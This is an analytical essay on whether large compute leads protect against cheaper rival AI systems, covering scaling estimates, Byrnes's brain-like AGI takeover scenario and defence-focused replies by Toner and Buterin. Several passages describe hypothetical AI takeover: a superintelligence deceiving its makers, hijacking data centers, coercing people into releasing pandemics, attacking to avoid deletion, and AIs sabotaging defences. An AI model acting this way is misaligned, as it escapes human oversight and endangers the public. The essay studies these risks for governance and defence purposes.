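METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its researchers found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. This measure has no ceiling, and there is some evidence that it grows as a power of training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examined two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5,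 in which the larger and smaller versions use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose almost linearly with compute across about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the Qwen horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

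Fogelson and colleagues use METR's trend to show a bounded and an unbounded measure side by side. Their frontier developer follows the seven-month doubling. Their fixed-budget developer starts from the same point, GPT-4 in March 2023, and follows the same path at 55% of the speed, because it benefits from better chips and algorithms but not from higher spending. The constants they publish give these figures:

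| | Late 2026 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task, frontier | 84% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget | 50% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Time horizon, frontier | 7 hours | 320 hours | 46 million hours |
| Time horizon, fixed budget | 1 hour | 8 hours | 5,700 hours |

The leader's advantage in success rate on four-minute tasks peaks at 10 percentage points around the start of 2025. On one-hour tasks it peaks at about 34 points in late 2026 and has nearly disappeared by 2040. On four-hour tasks it peaks at 47 points in early 2028. The advantage is larger and lasts longer on longer tasks. The gap in time horizon, however, keeps growing.

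Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts. One reason to read them that way is that the 46-million-hour horizon in the last column is over 5,000 years of nonstop work, and METR has no tasks that long. The fixed-budget developer is also hypothetical, with a curve based on assumed growth rates rather than measurements of small developers. Still, the example shows that someone comparing the same two systems in 2030 could report either that the small developer had nearly caught up or that it was 40 times behind.

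### What a million times more compute buys

Scaling laws also give a rough idea of how much a compute advantage improves performance at a single moment. Suppose a model must get T tokens right to complete a task, and gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is its loss above the floor. If the tokens are independent, it completes the task with probability e^(−LT), so when errors are rare, its chance of failing the task is about LT. Halving that chance means halving L, which takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.154, that is about 90 times as much.

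If each 90-fold increase in compute halves the error rate, an actor with a million times more compute than a rival can halve its error rate about three more times. It then makes roughly an eighth as many errors (8.4 times fewer).

If the small actor's system fails at 1% of the steps in some piece of work, the leader's would fail at about 0.12%. On a task with a single step, hardly anyone would notice. But many jobs need hundreds of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result:

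| Steps in the task | Small actor succeeds | Leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 89% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 55% |
| 5,000 | practically never | 0.3% |

The leader's advantage is decisive for tasks of a few hundred steps. It is small for short tasks, and for very long ones neither system is much use. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the longest task a system can complete with probability s when it gets each step right with probability p:

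H = ln s / ln p

The small actor's system has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. The leader's system has the same chance on a task of about 580 steps, about eight times as long, because it makes an eighth as many errors per step.

This formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word at a time and asking for the running total. Most models almost always got the first step right. But among those that answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. The error rate also rose during the task, partly because models that saw mistakes in their earlier answers made more of them. When the researchers planted false answers in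 the record, accuracy dropped further. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. The eightfold estimate could therefore be too high or too low. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, avoiding the early ones is worth more than the formula implies. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes would depend less on a low error rate.

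The factor of eight is uncertain because it depends on the exponent. At the rate Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro, a million times more compute would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 114, a much larger benefit. One possible reason for the difference is that average loss hides important abilities. Gundlach and colleagues point out that few tokens in ordinary text involve elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens.

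Different learning methods also have different exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports exponents of 0.093 for small transformers and 0.067 for small LSTMs trained on the same data. The transformer exponent is well below Chinchilla's 0.154, probably in part because the Chinchilla study used different data and tokenization. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* cites an exponent of 0.35 for image classifiers.

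| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the error | Reduction in error from a million times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs, small models | 0.067 | 31,000 times | 2.5-fold |
| Transformers, small models | 0.093 | 1,700 times | 3.6-fold |
| Language models, Chinchilla | 0.154 | 90 times | 8.4-fold |
| MMLU-Pro scores (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.34 | 7.5 times | 114-fold |
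| Image classifiers | 0.35 | 7 times | 126-fold |

With methods people already use, a million-fold advantage in compute could therefore reduce errors by a factor of anywhere from 2.5 to 126. A new algorithm for general AI could fall anywhere in this range, or outside it. If the exponent were low, the leader's hardware would protect others very little, even on unbounded measures, but if it were high, the leader could rely on its system for work that the small actor's system would almost never finish.

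### Limits of the convergence argument

Convergence requires small developers to benefit from everyone else's progress, but large companies keep some of their methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues accept that this could slow small developers substantially. They argue that bounded measures still converge eventually as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. This is true, but it doesn't establish when they would converge.

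Published methods may not help everyone equally either. Many past improvements in language-model training, not just transformers, gained more at large scale, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that new algorithms between 2012 and 2023 made training about 3,360 times as efficient at the scale of notable models in 2023, but perhaps only 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the larger figure, with a gain of about 350-fold at that scale. They extrapolated these numbers from models with fewer than 30 million weights, and modest changes in the measured exponents can put the larger figure anywhere from about 500 to 36,000.

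A 20-fold gain over ten years is 1.35-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold a year that the 2025 paper assumed for everyone. If the fixed-budget developer improved at the slower rate and its rival at the faster one, the loss gap after ten years would be about 0.30 instead of 0.09. This is an extreme case, since even $1,000 bought far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP. Fogelson and colleagues are right that this difference in rates doesn't change which measures converge, but it could delay convergence by many years.

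The delay matters because the gap on a bounded measure rises before it falls. While it is rising, observers can't tell from the gap whether small developers will eventually catch up. Gundlach and colleagues call the years of large advantage a "governance window". Like the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe, it would give trusted organisations time to work out safety procedures before everyone has powerful models. A sudden breakthrough that brought small developers close to the measure's ceiling at once might shorten or eliminate this window.

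It is also unclear whether general AI would have such a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues argue that language models have diminishing returns because they learn to predict human text, which contains only so many abilities. They are unsure whether their model applies to systems that generate their own training data or learn by trial and error, since these could acquire skills that no human text contains. A brain-like AGI would presumably be such a system. It could still reach 100% on any fixed exam, but it might have much more left to learn than a language model would.

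In some contests only the ranking matters. If a contract goes to whoever has the best system, a lead of 0.01% wins it as surely as a lead of 10%. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can't describe such cases, because the outcome depends on both competitors' abilities rather than one system's score. They mention that the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may also matter only relative to an opponent, or may have no upper limit. If so, a defender with more compute could keep an advantage even after everyone scores nearly 100% on the standard tests.

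But attackers and defenders don't necessarily need the same abilities. One model may be better at finding flaws in software, which can help an attacker, while another is better at writing repairs or noticing intrusions. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their method can help predict whether knowledge of hacking will reach small developers, but not which side will gain from it. Two developers could become equally good at finding flaws while the richer one stayed far ahead at repairing them, and the public would then be safer than a comparison of their ability to find flaws suggests. If the leader's lasting advantage were instead in finding flaws, and everyone were equally good at repairing them, its extra compute would do much less to protect the public.

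## The view that more compute gives no protection against brain-like AGI

The comparisons so far assume that a rich developer and a poor one both have their systems and compete for years. Steven Byrnes doubts there would be much competition. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a small group will take a new kind of AI from an obscure research project to *superintelligence* within two years, on hardware that tens of thousands of groups could afford. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The first such system could then overpower everyone else. This is a minority view. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

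### From obscure project to superintelligence

Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes from one simple learning algorithm. If so, a program that runs it would need no separate engineering for each kind of work, and nearly all the difficulty would lie in finding the algorithm. He expects a brain-like AGI to get much better at driving an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, as a person does.

He guesses that getting from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do that much work in two years. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

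Byrnes gives such a low number because he thinks a brain-like system can't become useful by imitation. Language models became useful early because they copy what people write, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. He also can't think of an obstacle that would keep the system from reaching superintelligence but still let it do things language models can't.

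He thinks training would take a couple of weeks, although people need decades to grow up. This is consistent with his other guesses. He estimates that the whole training run would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100 chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would complete in 23 days. A group that made a mistake could start again the next month.

Byrnes estimates that the whole transition would take zero to two years. Zero is possible because a single training run might go from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week. Even if the transition took two years, he expects few people to notice, since language models would be more useful until near the end. The developers would need little money, so they would have no pressing reason to sell an early version, and any engineer working on a product could be improving the system instead. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive before its developers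 have moved beyond testing.

Byrnes thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew the location of every large data center and what code it runs. He thinks one group with a long lead and excellent secrecy might decide to "burn" that lead on safety tests, but he expects this to slow things down by months at best.

The predictions that training will be cheap and that progress will be sudden are independent. Thousands of groups might be able to afford a brain-like system that improved slowly over ten years, and larger developers would then have time to respond. Byrnes's argument that more compute gives no protection therefore also requires sudden progress, which he supports mostly with his guess about person-years.

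### Free energy

Byrnes uses the idea of *free energy*, meaning unused opportunities to gain power, to explain what a superintelligence would do with its lead. He takes the idea from the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Examples are a profitable business that nobody has started, chips that nobody has hacked or secured, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. The amount of free energy depends on who is looking for it, so a market may offer nothing to a human trader or a mediocre AI but a great deal to a superintelligence.

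Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could make the world safer by using up these opportunities before a dangerous system arrives. If the good businesses already exist and the chips are secure, a newcomer has few ways to gain money or computing power. Pilz and colleagues hope the leading developers will use their head start in a similar way.

Byrnes doesn't think weaker systems would use up the opportunities open to a superintelligence before it arrives. If mediocre AGIs spread around the world for five years beforehand, they would use up the opportunities they could see. The superintelligence would see others, and could outbid or crush the earlier systems wherever it appeared. He expects the same result if progress comes in three or five steps, because at least one step would open up enough new opportunities for the newest system to overwhelm all earlier ones. He calls this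 position a *decisive strategic advantage*, in which an AI could crush or co-opt all its competitors if it chose to.

Adding steps makes each one smaller, and with enough steps the argument has to fail. Byrnes accepts this, but finds it implausible that progress would be that gradual. The argument about free energy therefore adds little, because it only shows what follows if progress is sudden. Anyone who expects gradual progress can agree with all of it and still expect the leaders to stay in control.

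If Byrnes is right, the largest compute owners have what an attacker most wants, so their hardware could make them targets rather than protect them. A superintelligence could take over any data center that its owner hasn't secured against it. Byrnes compares the first system to steal chips to a zombie outbreak, where each new zombie helps to create more.

### Arriving first and arriving later

The claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will win, however little compute it has, is in tension with the claim that small groups who build it later will still endanger a richer developer, though the two are easily confused. If the first builder wins and happens to be Google, latecomers may never become a danger, because Google could stop them from building anything. Latecomers matter if the first builder can't or won't use its advantage that way.

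Suppose a company with a million GPUs is the first to develop brain-like AGI. If each GPU can run one AGI, as Byrnes expects, the company can start a million copies on the day training ends. Byrnes lists several ways in which AI could surpass people, including more neurons, higher speed and copies that share what they learn. Most of these can be achieved with more compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the main reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that a human brain ten times larger, once it had adapted to its size, would gain about four standard deviations of IQ. So on Byrnes's own premises, if two developers have the algorithm, the one with far more compute should have a much stronger system.

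He is pessimistic anyway because he doesn't think the developer would control it. Unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, he expects a brain-like superintelligence to deceive its makers and not to care whether people live or die. More copies of such a system would only add to the danger. This seems to me the strongest reason for his conclusion, and it doesn't depend on how much compute other people have.

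If the developer did solve that problem, it would still have to use its system forcefully. Byrnes considers an AI that hacks into every data center on Earth, secures each one or destroys its chips, and then deletes itself, a step others have called a "pivotal act". He also considers an AI that hands its power to some trusted institution, and AIs with good motives that do what they think best rather than follow instructions. He points out that a pivotal act or a handover of power requires an AI to hold a decisive strategic advantage at some point, so everything depends on that AI working as intended.

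In his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes argued that attackers have the easier job and that people would hesitate to trust a defending AI with the powers it needs. Unlike an attacker, a company that wants to disable a stranger's computers abroad needs legal authority and a good deal of confidence in its own system.

Suppose the small group builds brain-like AGI first and the company copies its method. Training would hardly delay the company. If the work could be divided perfectly, 10,000 GPUs would finish 2 × 10²² FLOP in about half an hour, and even a very imperfect division might take only days. The delay would depend mainly on when the company learned the method. If the main ideas come from published research, as Byrnes expects, the company could start at almost the same time as everyone else. But if the group kept the last few steps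 secret, its system might already be at work when the company began.

Byrnes thinks that within days or weeks such a system could earn or steal large sums, break into nearly every computer system, and get people to release new pandemics and prevent rival AIs by hiring, bribing or threatening them. One commenter objected that chips and robots depend on long supply chains, so an AI that wrecked civilization would soon lose the industry that kept it running. Byrnes replied that the AI would need only a solar-powered chip and a remotely operated robot that could build more robots and scavenge parts.

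The objection may explain why a calculating AI would wait, but it applies less to human attackers or reckless AIs, because they may not plan to survive. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why an AI might attack a stronger opponent at poor odds. It may expect its developer to delete it, in which case even a small chance of success is better than none. It may want something short of world domination, or overestimate its chances. In these cases, latecomers stay dangerous to a richer developer even without a decisive strategic advantage.

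### The case for a slower takeoff

According to Byrnes, Christiano objects that size, speed and copying can all help AI before it reaches human level. Developers would use them early to make up for other weaknesses, leaving no easy improvements for later. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. People who share his outlook also ask why nobody has already found the new algorithm if it is so valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps in profitable technologies are rare, but cites wheeled suitcases as an invention that could have come much earlier. He says that progress would be gradual only if something held the system back, and he can't think of anything that would let it do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

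Greenblatt replies that an early version of brain-like AGI might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and that researchers would then spend years bringing this down. With the central estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for a lifetime, the early version would cost $600 million to train at the Grok 4 run's price per FLOP, and only frontier developers could afford it. With Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP, it would cost $20 million, which a well-funded start-up could raise. If compute efficiency improved 4-fold a year, the thousandfold improvement would take five years. Achieving it in two years would require a more than 30-fold improvement each year.

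In July 2026 Byrnes added a response to *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks the usual story of language models gaining many orders of magnitude from a long series of small improvements is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it's true, he thinks it's because the models depend on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like AGI wouldn't. He may be right about the cause, but that only removes a reason to expect slow progress and doesn't show that brain-like AGI would improve fast.

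AlphaZero is also weaker evidence for Byrnes's view than it seems. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute, based on a gain of two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase. For general AI near the level of top humans, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held over the same range, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. Starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's training run used. Thousands of groups could then afford to train an AGI as capable as a skilled person, but only the largest developers could afford to train a strongly superhuman one. That would be close to the outcome Pilz and colleagues describe.

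Another commenter argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. AI researchers might then find them one at a time, with a somewhat better system after each. Byrnes answered that a system with only some of the innovations wouldn't do anything that existing AI can't. A third participant compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through simpler engines that worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Gradual and sudden progress both seem possible, probably depending on whether researchers reinvent the brain's algorithm or copy it.

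Greenblatt thinks there is about a 10% chance that AI will suddenly jump ahead by at least two years' worth of recent progress before it can fully automate AI research. He thinks there is only about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group gets there. This second scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's two-year transition, so the 3% understates how much of Byrnes's view Greenblatt takes seriously.

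In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell uses hardware limits to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argues that an undiscovered algorithm many orders of magnitude better than the brain's is unlikely, because evolution has already explored brain designs thoroughly and researchers have rediscovered the same solutions. He estimates that training a human-level AGI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. To improve itself, an AI would have to train a successor, perhaps with ten times more compute each time. Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. At the upper training estimate, even an AI that seized all of them couldn't quite get one level above human in a week.

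That limit has loosened. The Grok 4 run alone used as much compute as Cannell's million GPUs would deliver in about six days. Cannell also said an explosion would become more likely if the low end of his estimate proved right, if training across scattered computers improved a lot, or if far more GPUs came up for rent. He was arguing against an explosion within hours or days, and some commenters on his essay who also expected something slower still thought AI might improve a hundredfold in 6 to 12 months.

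At the price of compute in the Grok 4 run, Cannell's training estimate comes to between $1 million and $100 million, which many companies could pay. If he is right, the largest developers have more time to respond, but other people could still get general AI.

### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

All of this would matter less if language models reached superintelligence first. Their training is expensive, so the largest developers would probably reach it before anyone else and could use their systems to look for the brain-like algorithm. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever developers added to them. He said, for example, that they couldn't found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

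Language models have since improved a great deal. In early 2026 METR put the time horizon of the strongest models at more than ten hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure, and programmers were handing them whole projects. Byrnes has conceded that he would probably have guessed lower. He now avoids saying that language models will "plateau", because they may keep improving in many ways while still lacking something people have.

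Byrnes thinks language models lack the ability to keep building new knowledge on top of new knowledge. People invented language, mathematics and industry without anyone giving them training data. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a data center for a century, could do anything similar. They can work with a new idea while it is in their input, but to build on it for years, they would have to change their weights. He expects models that train on their own conclusions to lock in their mistakes.

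Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that models still depend mostly on imitation, even though developers now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Imitation teaches a model something with every word, whereas reinforcement learning may take orders of magnitude more text to teach it anything new. In his view, imitation supplies the ways of reasoning, and reinforcement learning mainly improves the model's sense of when to use each one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives him some support. It finds that the usual set-up treats the model's situation as only the text so far, which makes the problem so simple that it doesn't quite need reinforcement learning.

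This is stronger evidence about where the models' abilities come from than about their limits. A model that mostly learned when to use known methods could still solve problems that nobody had solved, if the right combination of those methods was enough. Nobody can run the century-long experiment, and a system that failed it might still do most of the work of AI research.

The new paradigm might also be less new than Byrnes expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers where general AI would branch off from a family tree of AI methods that runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to transformers in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. General AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. The later it branches off, the more of today's chips, software and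 expertise would carry over, and the better placed the largest developers would be to find the new method or adopt it quickly.

Greenblatt expects developers to combine the old and new methods. They could give an early brain-like system 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation training on the best human data, which would make it useful sooner and smooth its progress. Byrnes thinks this would get in the way of learning, because the system would have a reflex to repeat things it doesn't understand, whereas a person would ask what they mean. If Greenblatt is right, the new method would first appear as an improvement to the large developers' own models, where their compute would help most.

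## The view that a temporary lead is enough if it is used to prepare

Some writers argue that the largest developers don't need a permanent lead, and that a lead of a few years may be enough if it reveals what is coming and people use the time to prepare. Their reason is that some defenses don't require a better AI than the attacker's, though they have to be in place before the attack. For example, a hospital with its own generators can keep working through an attack on the power grid, whichever AI system the attackers used.

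### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Like the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe, the buffer ends when a dangerous capability is widely available, but it can begin before the capability exists, once forecasters clearly see it coming. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

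Toner agrees about the danger but doubts that anyone can stop the spread for long. A government can track who is closest to AGI by watching the few largest training runs, but to stop novices from getting help making smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

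Helen Toner would rather use the buffer to build defenses. Governments could teach power grid operators about AI-driven attacks, and software companies could build the newest models' abilities into security products before attackers have those abilities. Against pandemics, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field. Using a stronger AI to protect against weaker ones, as Pilz and colleagues propose, is only one part of her strategy. In *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that the quality of the best model matters less for cyber defense than whether a water plant has a tool its staff can use.

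Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while, which delays the spread. Better forecasts can also lengthen it by letting preparation start sooner. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's tests showed its models were close to doing so.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

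*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for finding such defenses. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it spreads. This is like adapting to a warmer climate rather than cutting emissions.

Their framework follows a harm from the development of an AI system to its final effects. Restrictions on AI act on its development and diffusion. Adaptation acts later, through *avoidance* of harmful use, *defence* against the initial harm, and *remedy* of the damage that follows. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people:

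| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing emails | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Offer it only through an online service and cut off abusers |
| Use | A criminal targets the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: hide staff contact details and threaten punishment |
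| Initial harm | An employee falls for an email, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | Remedy: plant false documents, and give experts less reason to work for that state |

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. If each measure halves one of these numbers, expected damage falls to an eighth. But if cheap AI leads to 100 times as many attempts, each measure has to cut its number by a factor of about 4.6 to keep expected damage where it was.

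Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, and put them in place while measuring how well they work. They call the capacity to do this *resilience*. This cycle can be slow, and they note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage may be irreversible.

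### Defense by the second-strongest AI

Toner leaves out AI systems that turn against people on their own. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a similar argument to that danger in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the worst ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, a superintelligence covers the prairies with factories, then releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone.

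Buterin objects that in this scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly as they are today. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can by then equip buildings with filters, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air, and sensors that detect infections and unfamiliar viruses.

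He guesses that cleaner air would reduce the spread of airborne diseases 4-fold, instant testing and quarantine 3-fold, and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, within his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. He says this would stop even measles. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would barely be enough, and a 10-fold reduction wouldn't be.

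The reduction also depends on how many places have the equipment. Suppose the full set of measures covers a share c of the situations in which people infect each other, and the rest have no protection. If each patient would otherwise infect R₀ people, the new number is

R = R₀ · [(1 − c) + c/18]

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1:

| Share of infections covered | R for a disease with R₀ = 3 | R for a disease with R₀ = 15 |
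|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Defenders could stop the milder disease by covering about 71% of infections, but would need to cover about 99% to stop the more contagious one. A good filter design therefore helps little until most buildings have filters, and an attacker might choose a pathogen that spreads at least as easily as measles.

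Buterin thinks even imperfect defenses could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, if they gave an attack a high chance of partly failing. This seems plausible for an AI with a lot to lose, but less so for one that expects its developer to delete it.

### Why Buterin wants defenses spread widely

Buterin doesn't want the world to depend on the leading developer for protection, because the leader might be the danger. If everyone relies on one AI and it turns out to have bad goals, nobody has the means to resist it. He also worries about military projects, which governments tend to exempt from their own safety rules, and about a powerful AI taking over a central surveillance system and using it to attack. He would rather make people harder to attack than try to track down every attacker.

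Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) turns this into a general program of developing technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't concentrate power. He imagines a 2042 in which city residents carry air testers and any modern hospital can make a new vaccine from open-source instructions. He expects freely available AI tools to let developers find software flaws before release. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have AI models that run on their own devices and act in their interests.

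Buterin's plan works only if the leading AI does not control local security forces, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need defenses. He says defense is unrealistic if nobody else comes close to keeping up with the leading actor.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks such a world is likely. Kokotajlo (2025) wrote in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that even a six-month lead is probably too big for defenders to overcome, since the stronger AI could find a strategy they missed or sabotage their countermeasures. Tom Davidson replied that six months seems fine when large physical projects take years. Abram Demski pointed out that the defenses would have to come from AI systems, and if the best ones were allied against people, they could fail to produce them or produce poor versions. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their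 own list of the best defenses, so a suspicious gap in the AI's list would stand out. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what counted as suspicious.

A cheap training method would partly help with this problem. If thousands of groups could train general AI, the leader would find it harder to get far ahead or to control every system that could build defenses. But there would also be more potential attackers, and Toner's buffer would be shorter. Toner favors keeping new capabilities private for a time, while Buterin warns that opposition to open-weight models could leave everyone dependent on one leader. Which approach is safer may depend on how well prepared people are. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that the same model could be acceptable to release in a resilient society but too dangerous to release in a fragile one.

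### Noticing the danger early

Defenders need to see a capability coming to prepare for it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could spot new capabilities by having developers report their compute use and register large training runs. The brain-like AGI that Byrnes imagines, which would cost $20,000 to train, wouldn't show up in such a register. Its makers might not test it either, so the first public sign of a new capability could be an attack.

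Toner could reply that the world has already been warned about engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids. People can see that hospitals need backup power and that DNA suppliers should screen their orders without predicting the algorithm. This is a good answer for familiar dangers but not for unfamiliar ones, and Demski thinks a hostile superintelligence would probably find a more effective way to kill people than any that people can think of.

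### Finishing in time

The buffer also has to last longer than it takes to develop and install the defenses. Suppose small actors are five years behind the frontier and the defenses take three years. If compute efficiency normally improves 4-fold a year, a sudden 16-fold fall in training costs removes the two spare years. A 10,000-fold fall, as in the earlier example of a sudden jump, removes more than six years. The gap can be short even without a jump. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were only 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

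Toner acknowledges that a very short buffer might not be enough to prevent catastrophic attacks, because a teenager in a basement can use a new model long before thousands of infrastructure operators have checked their old code. She expects a dangerous transition period even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that one discovery that makes models cheaper to train could undermine a strategy based on restricting access, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in resilience. They think this possibility makes preparation more important. I think this is the best reply to the problem of sudden jumps, but it changes the original view. If the lead might vanish without notice, defenders can't wait for a capability to appear and then use the leader's head start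 to prepare. They have to build defenses before they know exactly what they will need.

People may not use the lead to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires many agencies and industries to work together, that the US government is bad at this, and that restricting a few AI companies is politically easier. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by other AIs. To strengthen incentives, Buterin proposes making the owners of hacked equipment legally liable when an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their systems even if no government program paid for it.

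Buterin also suggests an emergency pause that would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use each week. He argues that early versions of new kinds of AI depend especially heavily on compute. If early brain-like AGI needed 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, as Greenblatt thinks it might, the pause could delay it. But the plan exempts consumer hardware, so if one gaming GPU were enough, attackers could keep training while the largest defenders lost most of their compute. Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap, since he expects laptops to be able to do what a supercomputer can do now in about five years.

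### Defenses that outlast the next system

Some defenses stop working once attackers have better AI. Fixing the flaws that today's models can find doesn't protect against a later model that finds others. A sudden breakthrough could give attackers several generations of improvement at once, while defenders were still preparing for the previous generation. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make already available models much better at hacking. The June 2026 paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* also considers how access to advanced capabilities can grow without a new model.

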